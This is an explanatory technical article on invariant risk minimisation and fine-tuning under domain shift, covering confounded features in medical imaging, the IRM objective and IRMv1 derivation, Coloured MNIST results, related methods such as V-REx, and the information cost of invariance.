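# Invariant risk minimisation and fine-tuning under domain shift: the trade-off between accuracy and invariance

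## The problem and the two approaches

Domain shift occurs when a machine-learning model is trained on data from some sources and then used on data from another, such as X-rays from a new hospital, photographs from a new camera or comments from a new website. Accuracy often falls, sometimes badly. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is meant to prevent this by building a predictor only on relations between input and label that hold in every training source. Fine-tuning can repair the model afterwards by training it further on labelled examples from the new source, using any relation that predicts the label there. This creates a trade-off between accuracy and invariance, because a relation that holds in only one source can improve predictions there but make the model less reliable elsewhere.

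### Domains and unstable features

A *domain* is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning how often each input and label occur together. (Much of the literature calls this an "environment".) The *target domain* is the one in which people will use and judge the model. A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distributions of two domains, and *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) lists the forms it can take. A label may become more or less common, as when one hospital has more pneumonia than another. The inputs may look different because the camera is new. The probability of a label given an input may also change, which is called concept shift. Concept shift causes most of the trouble here, because a rule that was correct in training can be wrong in the target domain.

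Ordinary training, formally called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), ignores domains and minimises the average error over all the training data pooled together. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the task of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most photographs of cows have grass in them and most photographs of camels have sand, so a network can reach a low training error by sorting green backgrounds from beige ones, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

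Invariant risk minimisation starts by keeping the data sources separate. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. Both figures are high, so grass looks like an excellent clue in the pooled data. Only the difference between the two figures shows that the clue depends on where the picture was taken, and the usual practice of shuffling all the examples together destroys that information.

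*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as *stable* if the probability of the label given the feature is the same in every domain. Once the feature's value is known, knowing the domain doesn't help predict the label. If knowing the domain does help, the feature is *unstable*. Many papers call unstable features "spurious", which can be misleading because these features may still help predict the label within a domain. In cattle country, for example, grass carries real information, and a model that ignores it will make some mistakes that a model using it would avoid.

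### Confounded information

A feature may predict the label in one domain but not in another, often because a third variable influences both the feature and the label. Such a variable is called a *confounder*, and frequently nobody has recorded it. *Confounded information* is the information about the label that the feature carries only because of the confounder.

For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems. At one of them, Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common in the wards' portable scans (41.1%) than in the emergency department's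 (32.8%). A network distinguished the two departments' images with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the visual difference only when they went through images by hand.

A patient's condition is related to the chance of pneumonia and also affects where in the hospital the scan takes place, and therefore which machine is used. Each machine leaves its own mark on the image, so at Mount Sinai the mark helps with the diagnosis even though the machine does not cause pneumonia. If another hospital had the machines in the opposite locations, the same mark would suggest the wrong diagnosis.

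The effect was much larger between hospitals than within one. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays counted as positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. It scored 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

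These comparisons mix several differences between hospitals, so the researchers also built training sets of 20,000 patients in which only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.

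Models often rely on confounded information, but not always. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a fracture detector that scored 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When they matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, scanner, department and other recorded variables, the score dropped to 0.52. An older fracture model by another group scored 0.99 both before and after similar matching, though fewer variables were available to match on.

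The difficulty persists in much larger pretrained models. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models pretrained on microscope images of tissue. In nine of them, an image's fifty nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation shared its medical centre more often than its cancer type. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports robustness deficits in all 20 models tested. Whether this affects a diagnosis depends on the data used to train the final classifier. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) increased the correlation between diagnosis and medical centre in the training slides while keeping the two uncorrelated in the test slides, and accuracy fell steadily in most configurations. They also tried subtracting each centre's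 statistical signature from the features. This lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations, and by 0.63 points on average over all 48. The change is small, but it suggests that removing the trace of a domain can also remove useful information.

A confounded feature can still predict the label reliably across domains. If most hospitals reserve portable scanners for their sickest patients, the scanner's mark predicts illness in most hospitals. Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on this mark might generalise well but be of little use to a doctor, who already knows that the patient is very ill. The relationship becomes unstable when the confounder itself changes between domains. Reddy and colleagues explain that a hidden variable can shift without changing the probability of the label given the observed inputs if it affects the label only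 through those inputs. If it affects the inputs and the label separately, a shift can change that probability.

### IRM and the two kinds of fine-tuning

IRM takes training data already divided into domains and seeks a representation of the input (a set of features computed from it) on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. This representation should leave out grass, because the best way to use it differs from country to country. The hope is that the remaining features stay predictive in domains outside the training set.

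Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on further examples, adjusting all or some of its weights. If the examples come from the target domain, the model can learn any feature that predicts the label there, including the grass and the scanner's mark.

Papers use "fine-tuning" for two procedures. *Target fine-tuning* is further training on labelled data from the target domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes doing this with a small number of target examples as a common way to deal with distribution shift. *Source fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on the training domains only. The researchers trained the pneumonia network this way. They started with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned the network on X-rays from the training hospitals, using none from Indiana to train it for pneumonia. Source fine-tuning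 can therefore teach a model the confounded relations of the training hospitals, while target fine-tuning teaches it those of the hospital where it will be used.

The word "fine-tuning" in a paper's title does not reliably show which procedure the paper means. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) is about text models that must work in a new domain without data from it, and it warns that its method should not replace collecting target-domain data when the stakes are high and small losses matter. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses the term for label-free training that makes pathology models less sensitive to the scanner, which is closer in purpose to IRM than to target fine-tuning.

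### What developers have from the target domain

Which methods are even possible depends on what the developers can get from the target domain before they deploy the model.

Developers may have no data from the target domain. Researchers call this setting *domain generalisation*, and IRM belongs here. A company that sells one diagnostic model to hospitals it has no data from is in this position. Its realistic alternative to IRM is ERM on the pooled training data, with or without starting from a pretrained model.

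They may have inputs without labels, such as X-rays from the new hospital with no diagnoses. Researchers usually call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation, as *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines it. Unlabelled X-rays show which scanners the hospital uses and how its images look. They do not by themselves show whether the patients on one scanner are sicker than those on another, so a method that uses the scanner's mark must assume something about how the mark relates to the other features.

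They may instead have some labelled examples, in which case they can use target fine-tuning. The labels directly resolve what the unlabelled X-rays leave uncertain, though only as far as the number of labels allows.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, sorts methods the same way, placing IRM among those for no access to the target domain and fine-tuning among those for labelled access. There are therefore two separate comparisons to make. IRM is compared with ERM when there are no target labels, and the result is not evidence about fine-tuning. If target labels are available, the comparison is between IRM and fine-tuning, but fine-tuning doing better there is no argument against IRM in a hospital without labels.

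### Two yardsticks

"Better" also needs a definition. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in a domain $e$, written $R^e(f)$, is its expected error on examples from that domain. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its *worst-case risk*, the highest risk over the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of all domains considered possible:

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

If the model will be used in a single known target domain $T$, a simpler measure is its risk there, $R^{T}(f)$. The worst-case risk depends heavily on which domains the set includes. Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical domains as well as observed ones, and each added domain can only raise the worst-case risk or leave it unchanged.

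Target risk and worst-case risk can favour different predictors, as the toy dataset Coloured MNIST shows. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this dataset of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9). Because of random errors in the labels, a digit's shape gives the correct answer 75% of the time in every domain, but the reliability of colour varies. If colour matches the label in 90% of the target domain's images and in only 10% of another possible domain's, a predictor that uses shape alone has a risk of 0.25 in both domains. A predictor that uses colour alone has a risk of 0.10 in the target domain and 0.90 in the other, so its target risk is lower but its worst-case risk is much higher. A developer with labels from the other domain could still predict well there by reversing the colour rule, since a colour that is wrong 90% of the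 time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time.

The conflict also appears, in milder form, with real images. *VFM-UDA++* (2025) tests networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or pedestrian, and scores them out of 100 by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The networks were trained on labelled scenes from a video game, then adapted to unlabelled real photographs. Adaptation to one real dataset, Cityscapes, gave 77.1 on Cityscapes and 61.3 on WildDash2, a more varied dataset not used for adaptation. Adaptation to a mixture of real datasets gave 73.4 on Cityscapes and 63.0 on WildDash2. With a richer set of synthetic training scenes, using the mixture instead of Cityscapes alone lowered the Cityscapes score less (from 79.3 to 78.6) and raised the WildDash2 score more (from 61.8 to 67.1). WildDash2 is still one test set with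 one average score, and results in a true worst case could be quite different.

The survey that sorts methods by access to target data rates the generalisation of fine-tuning as "poor" and that of domain generalisation methods as "strong". Those ratings make sense only for performance across many domains. Fine-tuning could easily be the better choice for one hospital with its own labelled X-rays. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) explains that, when the data have hidden confounders, predictors built on causes and predictors built on correlations are optimal under different kinds of shift, so neither is the better choice for every new domain.

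## How invariant risk minimisation works

### From finding causes to training networks

IRM adapts an idea from statistical work on identifying which variables cause an outcome, not only which ones predict it. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causes. Changing the direct causes of an outcome $Y$, or any other variables, does not alter how $Y$ responds to those causes, as long as nobody interferes with $Y$ itself. A regression of $Y$ on all its direct causes should therefore have the same coefficients and spread of errors in every domain, while regressions on other sets of variables often differ between domains.

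Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, uses this property to search for causes. It fits a regression on every subset of the variables and tests whether each fit is the same in all domains. It then reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an invariant subset, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, no variable outside the true set can appear in every passing subset, so the method reports a false cause at most 5% of the time.

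This makes the method very conservative. With data from only one domain, it has nothing to compare, so it reports no causes. Adding domains may increase the number of causes it can identify and never reduces it. Peters and colleagues prove that it can find all the causes of $Y$ in a linear model with Gaussian noise if, for example, the data include a separate intervention on every variable other than $Y$.

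The search is impractical for images, because twenty variables already have more than a million subsets and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Individual pixels are also poor candidates for causes since, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, causation happens between the objects in front of the camera. A method for images therefore has to build suitable variables from the pixels before it can test which relations are stable.

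### The objective

IRM therefore learns its variables. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The training problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

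where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training domains and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. The first part asks for low total error, as ERM does. The constraint adds that, given the features, nobody could lower the error in any one training domain by swapping $w$ for a classifier fitted to that domain alone. The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation.

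For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), and with no restriction on the classifier, the constraint amounts to a condition on averages. Whenever a feature value $h$ occurs in two domains $e$ and $e'$, the average label must be the same in both:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

With a yes-or-no label, the average is the probability of "yes", so this condition is the definition of a stable feature. With a numerical label, the condition is weaker than that definition, because the noise around the average may still differ between domains.

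A representation that ignores the input can also satisfy the constraint, for instance when the label is equally common in every environment. Only the requirement for low error rules out such representations.

### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the objective with three variables. $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

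Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ stands for Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance differs between domains, and the task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ by least squares. There are three regressions to try:

- On $X_1$ alone, the coefficient is 1.
- On $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{2})$.
- On both together, the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$.

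The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The last column of the table gives the coefficients in a much less noisy domain outside the training set.

| Coefficient | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ | $\sigma^2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, used alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$, used alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| $X_1$, used with $X_2$ | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| $X_2$, used with $X_1$ | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

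Only the regression on $X_1$ alone is the same in every domain. If $X_2$ is added, even the coefficient on $X_1$ changes between domains, because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a fixed amount of noise. That noise makes up a smaller share of the variation in $X_2$ in domains where $Y$ varies more.

ERM on equal amounts of data from the two training domains gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.06 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.94. This lowers the error in both domains compared with using $X_1$ alone, but the error can be much larger in other possible domains. In a domain where $X_2$ is held at a million, the ERM prediction would be off by more than 900,000, while the rule that uses $X_1$ alone would be unaffected. Because $X_2$ can be arbitrarily extreme, that rule is the only one of these with a finite worst-case risk.

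Several older techniques also fail on this example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the highest error among the training domains amounts to ERM with the domains reweighted, and any weighting of these two domains still favours $X_2$. Looking for features that have the same distribution in every domain would exclude $X_1$, because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction also rejects $X_1$, because the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. IRM accepts $X_1$ because its best coefficient is the same in both domains.

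### From the objective to IRMv1

The exact objective is hard to optimise because every change to the representation requires finding the best classifier in each domain again. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in stages.

They begin by turning the constraint into a penalty. Each domain contributes its error plus a term $\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from being optimal there:

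$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts. At zero only the error remains, as in ERM.

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for the domain. For least squares there is a formula for the best classifier:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]$$

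The example with three variables shows why this distance is a poor penalty. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where the number $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and let $w=(1,0)$, so that the prediction is $X_1$. The right answer is $c=0$, which removes $X_2$ from the representation. For any other $c$, the best classifier can undo the scaling by dividing by $c$, and the penalty works out as

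$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma^2=10$, the penalty is zero at exactly $c=0$ but about 8,000 at $c=0.01$, and it falls steadily as $c$ grows. An optimiser that follows the slope would therefore move away from the right answer. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large $c$. By this formula it levels off at 0.83, which does not change the argument.)

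The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so they multiply it out and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that an optimal classifier must satisfy:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \right\|^2$$

This is still zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth curve with its lowest point at $c=0$.

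The penalty can still be reduced without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and an optimiser could repeat this until the penalty vanished. Fixing $w$ in advance prevents this. It does not limit which predictors can be learned, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $w$ can be the number 1. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier.

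Finally, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is, up to a constant factor, the squared gradient of the error with respect to $w$. A gradient is available for other losses too, including cross-entropy, and this gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce the error in a domain. For the ERM solution to the example, the gradient is about 0.59 in the domain with $\sigma^2=10$ and about −0.59 in the domain with $\sigma^2=20$, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first domain and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM produces this solution. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they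 cannot cancel. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ has a gradient of zero in both domains.

Even in this simple setting, the penalty can have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts. It also measures only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss, so a predictor can have zero penalty without being invariant.

### The linear guarantee

Invariance in the training domains is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does under certain assumptions, in their Theorem 9. The label depends linearly on some stable features $Z_1$, and the input is a linear mixture of these with other features $Z_2$:

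$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, and some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from the input. $Z_2$ may be related to the noise in any way, so it can share a hidden common cause with the label. Such a confounder between $Z_1$ and the label would generally violate the independence assumption.

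The theorem also requires enough training domains, and they must differ sufficiently from one another. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation is a matrix of rank $r$ (it keeps $r$ independent features), the number of domains must exceed

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

The training domains must also lie in "linear general position", meaning that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]x-\mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$ from the different domains span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset do not help, because they have the same distribution. If the conditions hold, a linear representation that gives an invariant predictor in the training domains also gives one in all possible domains.

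The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a predictor satisfies the invariance condition in every training domain but differs from the stable rule. Each domain then yields a vector that the representation must map to zero. Because the representation is a matrix of rank $r$, these vectors can span at most $d-r$ dimensions, but the diversity condition requires them to span more.

Invariant causal prediction needs Gaussian data and particular kinds of intervention to guarantee that it finds all the causes. This theorem requires neither, but it does require many domains. With 100 input dimensions and a representation that keeps 50 features, it requires at least 53. Even the three-variable example would need four domains, but it has only two.

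In practice, fewer domains may be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations with ten causes of the label, ten effects of it and, in some versions, hidden confounders. They used three training domains, although the theorem would require at least 13. IRM still recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM, usually by orders of magnitude. It also beat invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the true causes. The researchers suggest that in some problems only the stable features can match across even two domains. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models, so the guarantee does not cover a neural network that reads X-rays.

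### The Coloured MNIST experiment

Coloured MNIST tests IRM on a nonlinear problem. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled low digits 0 and high digits 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They set each digit's colour to match its final label, then flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain. Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, which makes it a better predictor than shape (75%), but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

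They trained small neural networks on the two training domains, with these average accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM did much worse than guessing in the test domain because it had learned to rely on colour. IRM was less accurate than ERM in training but kept most of its accuracy in the test domain. The only evidence in training that colour was unreliable was that it matched the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other.

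IRM did not completely remove the network's reliance on colour, and it scored about six points lower on the test than the network that never saw colour. When the researchers plotted how often each output score corresponded to the label 1, the curves for different domains were closer together under IRM than under ERM, but they still differed at extreme scores. The researchers suspect there were too few examples there to estimate the difference. The experiment also suits IRM unusually well, because the colour rule reverses in the test domain, so any remaining reliance on colour greatly reduces accuracy.

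### Other ways to look for invariance

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty. Its method, V-REx, adds the variance of the errors across the $m$ training domains to their sum:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f)$$

The weight $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$. In Coloured MNIST, a predictor that uses colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other, while a predictor that uses shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A strong enough penalty on unequal errors therefore favours shape. V-REx's accuracy was 71.5% in training and 68.7% in the test, close to IRM's. The researchers used the test set to tune some of the methods they compared, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

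V-REx and IRM give different results when some domains are noisier than others. In the example with three variables, using $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. V-REx penalises this difference even though $X_1$ is the right choice, and it did poorly in simulations of this kind. It did better than IRM on versions of Coloured MNIST in which the mix of digits or colours also differed between the training domains. The researchers tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. When the imbalance was severe, IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did in 2% to 24% of the settings, depending on the kind of imbalance.

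*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) solves the original two-level problem in another way. Each domain has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the averaged classifier's error in its own domain. Once no classifier can reduce that error by changing alone, the averaged classifier is an invariant predictor. The paper proves this for linear classifiers and many nonlinear ones.

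Invariance is also connected to calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, 70% are pneumonia, and likewise for every other predicted probability. If it is calibrated at every hospital, the average outcome for a given prediction is the same everywhere, which is the condition IRM imposes. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) take this observation from Wald and colleagues and use it to check what IRM has learned. On Coloured MNIST, a larger IRMv1 penalty reduced the calibration error in the test domain, but part of the improvement came from less confident predictions, which moved closer to 50%. Calibration alone is therefore not enough, because if half the labels in every domain are 1, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated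 but can't distinguish the classes.

### The case for invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues defend invariance mainly as a way to predict beyond the range of the training data. Minimising the highest error among the training domains protects a model in domains that lie between them. In the three-variable example, these are domains with noise levels between those seen in training, whereas the rule based on $X_1$ works at any noise level. They compare this to physics, where the same equations describe a falling apple and an orbiting planet, so people have reason to trust them where nobody has measured. They also argue that invariance captures what matters about causation without requiring a causal diagram. If domains can differ through any intervention that leaves the label's average value given its causes unchanged, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk uses only the label's direct causes.

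*Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students suggest that not every problem needs IRM. They observe that people who label photographs by looking at them probably do so in much the same way everywhere, so the relation between image and label is already stable and ERM has a good chance of learning it. They expect invariance to be more useful when the label does not come from the image, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

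In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, makes a broader, philosophical case against training language models to give high probability to the text in their training data. If the false claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in that text, a model would learn to repeat it. A person would want to hear the same claim from newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers before believing it. Lopez-Paz concludes that agreement between independent sources is better evidence of truth than frequency within one source.

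Lopez-Paz relies mainly on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under every admissible change of viewpoint. In relativity, for example, an object's length depends on how the observer is moving, but a certain combination of distance and time does not, and physicists take the combination to be the more real of the two. Lopez-Paz adds that a theory's equations can outlast the objects it describes. Physicists still use Fresnel's equations for reflected light, though they have abandoned the ether he thought light travelled through. Lopez-Paz concludes that a machine learning model should learn the mechanism that connects input and label rather than the frequencies in a particular dataset.

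Lopez-Paz also makes the practical argument that beliefs that hold in many situations are more useful than precise beliefs about one. Most cyclists cannot draw a bicycle accurately, yet they can predict how one will behave at different speeds and in different weather. Nozick allowed that there may be a trade-off between how widely a description applies and how much it tells us about each case, and Lopez-Paz prefers descriptions that apply widely. A hospital that only wants good diagnoses for its own patients could reasonably prefer more detailed ones.

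The argument also depends on which changes of viewpoint are considered. Lopez-Paz acknowledges there is no general recipe for choosing them and calls this a central obstacle. In IRM, the training domains determine these changes. If a confounded feature such as the scanner's mark has the same relationship to the label in every training domain, IRM's penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

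Lopez-Paz also concedes that there was little evidence that IRM did better than ERM in practice. He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and how little a single label reveals about how a model reached its answer. Language models write longer answers, so he suggests asking one the same question from several perspectives and keeping only what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. He offers this as a sketch, without experiments, and notes that it would not catch errors that run throughout the training data.

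He argues that even a very large dataset would not remove the need for a special method for invariance, because the world keeps producing new conditions and a model in use is always working partly outside its training data. This answers the main objection he considers, that a large enough dataset would contain every correlation under every condition.

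## What a perfectly invariant predictor gives up

Suppose IRM has unlimited data, the optimiser finds the exact solution, and the resulting predictor is invariant in every domain, including the target. In most domains, this predictor will still do worse than the best predictor for that domain, because it ignores features that are informative there.

"The best predictor for a domain" means one fitted to unlimited labelled data from that domain. Fitting it requires target labels, so the gap is the most that target fine-tuning could recover, not the amount by which ERM beats IRM.

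### The cost in information

The increase in error from invariance has a simple formula when error is measured by log loss (also called cross-entropy). For each example, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake increases the loss much more than a hesitant one. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard result that the lowest log loss any classifier can reach using features $Z$ is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$, the average uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $Z$ is known. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

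An invariant predictor reaches this minimum for its own features in every domain, because IRM's constraint requires its classifier to be optimal there. The best predictor for domain $e$ can use the whole input $X$. The difference between them is

$$H(Y \mid \Phi(X), E=e) - H(Y \mid X, E=e) = I(Y; X \mid \Phi(X), E=e)$$

Here $E$ is the domain, and $E=e$ restricts everything to examples from domain $e$. $\Phi(X)$ is the set of features the invariant predictor uses. The left side is the uncertainty about the label given those features, minus the uncertainty given the whole input. The right side is a conditional mutual information, the amount by which the whole input reduces uncertainty about the label when $\Phi(X)$ is already known. The two sides are equal because $X$ determines $\Phi(X)$, so knowing both gives no more information about the label than knowing $X$ alone.

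A perfectly invariant predictor can never beat the best predictor that uses the whole input in a given domain, and it can match that predictor only if the discarded part of the input adds nothing about the label there. The gap between them varies across domains even though the invariant predictor stays the same. A confounded feature such as the scanner's mark widens the gap wherever the mark helps with the diagnosis. If the invariance breaks down in a new domain, the invariant predictor's probabilities are also wrong there, which widens the gap further.

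### Two worked examples

The best invariant predictor for Coloured MNIST uses shape alone and scores 75% in every domain. Let $p$ be the probability that a digit's colour disagrees with its label in a given domain. If the two labels are equally common, the best predictor for a single domain has an accuracy of

$$\max(75,\ 100p,\ 100(1-p))\,\%$$

because it follows whichever clue is more reliable, and reverses the colour rule when $p$ is above one half.

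| Probability that colour disagrees ($p$) | Best accuracy, shape alone | Best accuracy, both features | Log loss, shape alone | Log loss, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 75% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 (training) | 75% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 (test) | 75% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

In the test domain, predicting from reversed colour alone gives 90% accuracy, and adding shape does not improve on that. When the two clues disagree, reversed colour is still right 75% of the time, so the best prediction still follows it. When they agree, the prediction is right 96% of the time. Shape therefore improves the model's confidence estimates, which lowers the log loss from 0.33 to 0.28. Measuring only accuracy can miss this benefit entirely. At $p=0.4$, ignoring colour leaves accuracy unchanged but slightly raises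 the log loss.

A developer with no labels from the test domain cannot reach that 90%. The best predictor for an equal mix of the two training domains relies on the colour, so its accuracy in the test domain is 10%. Its log loss there is 1.38, about twice that of a model that always predicts 50%.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger in the example with three variables, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10, predicting from $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 10, since $X_1$ contains no information about the noise in $Y$. Using both variables gives $10/11$, or about 0.91, because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a little noise. In general the two errors are $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so the invariant rule's error is eleven times the minimum when the variance is 10, but only 10% above it when the variance is 0.1.

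### Equal features or equal labels

IRM requires the average label, given the features, to be the same in every domain. An older family of methods requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain, so that they don't reveal which domain an example came from. Papers call both requirements "invariance", but they have different drawbacks.

In the three-variable example, requiring equal feature distributions rules out every linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, including $X_1$ itself, except the one that is always zero. A linear predictor could then use neither variable. At a noise variance of 10, its error would be 20, the variance of $Y$, compared with 10 for the invariant rule.

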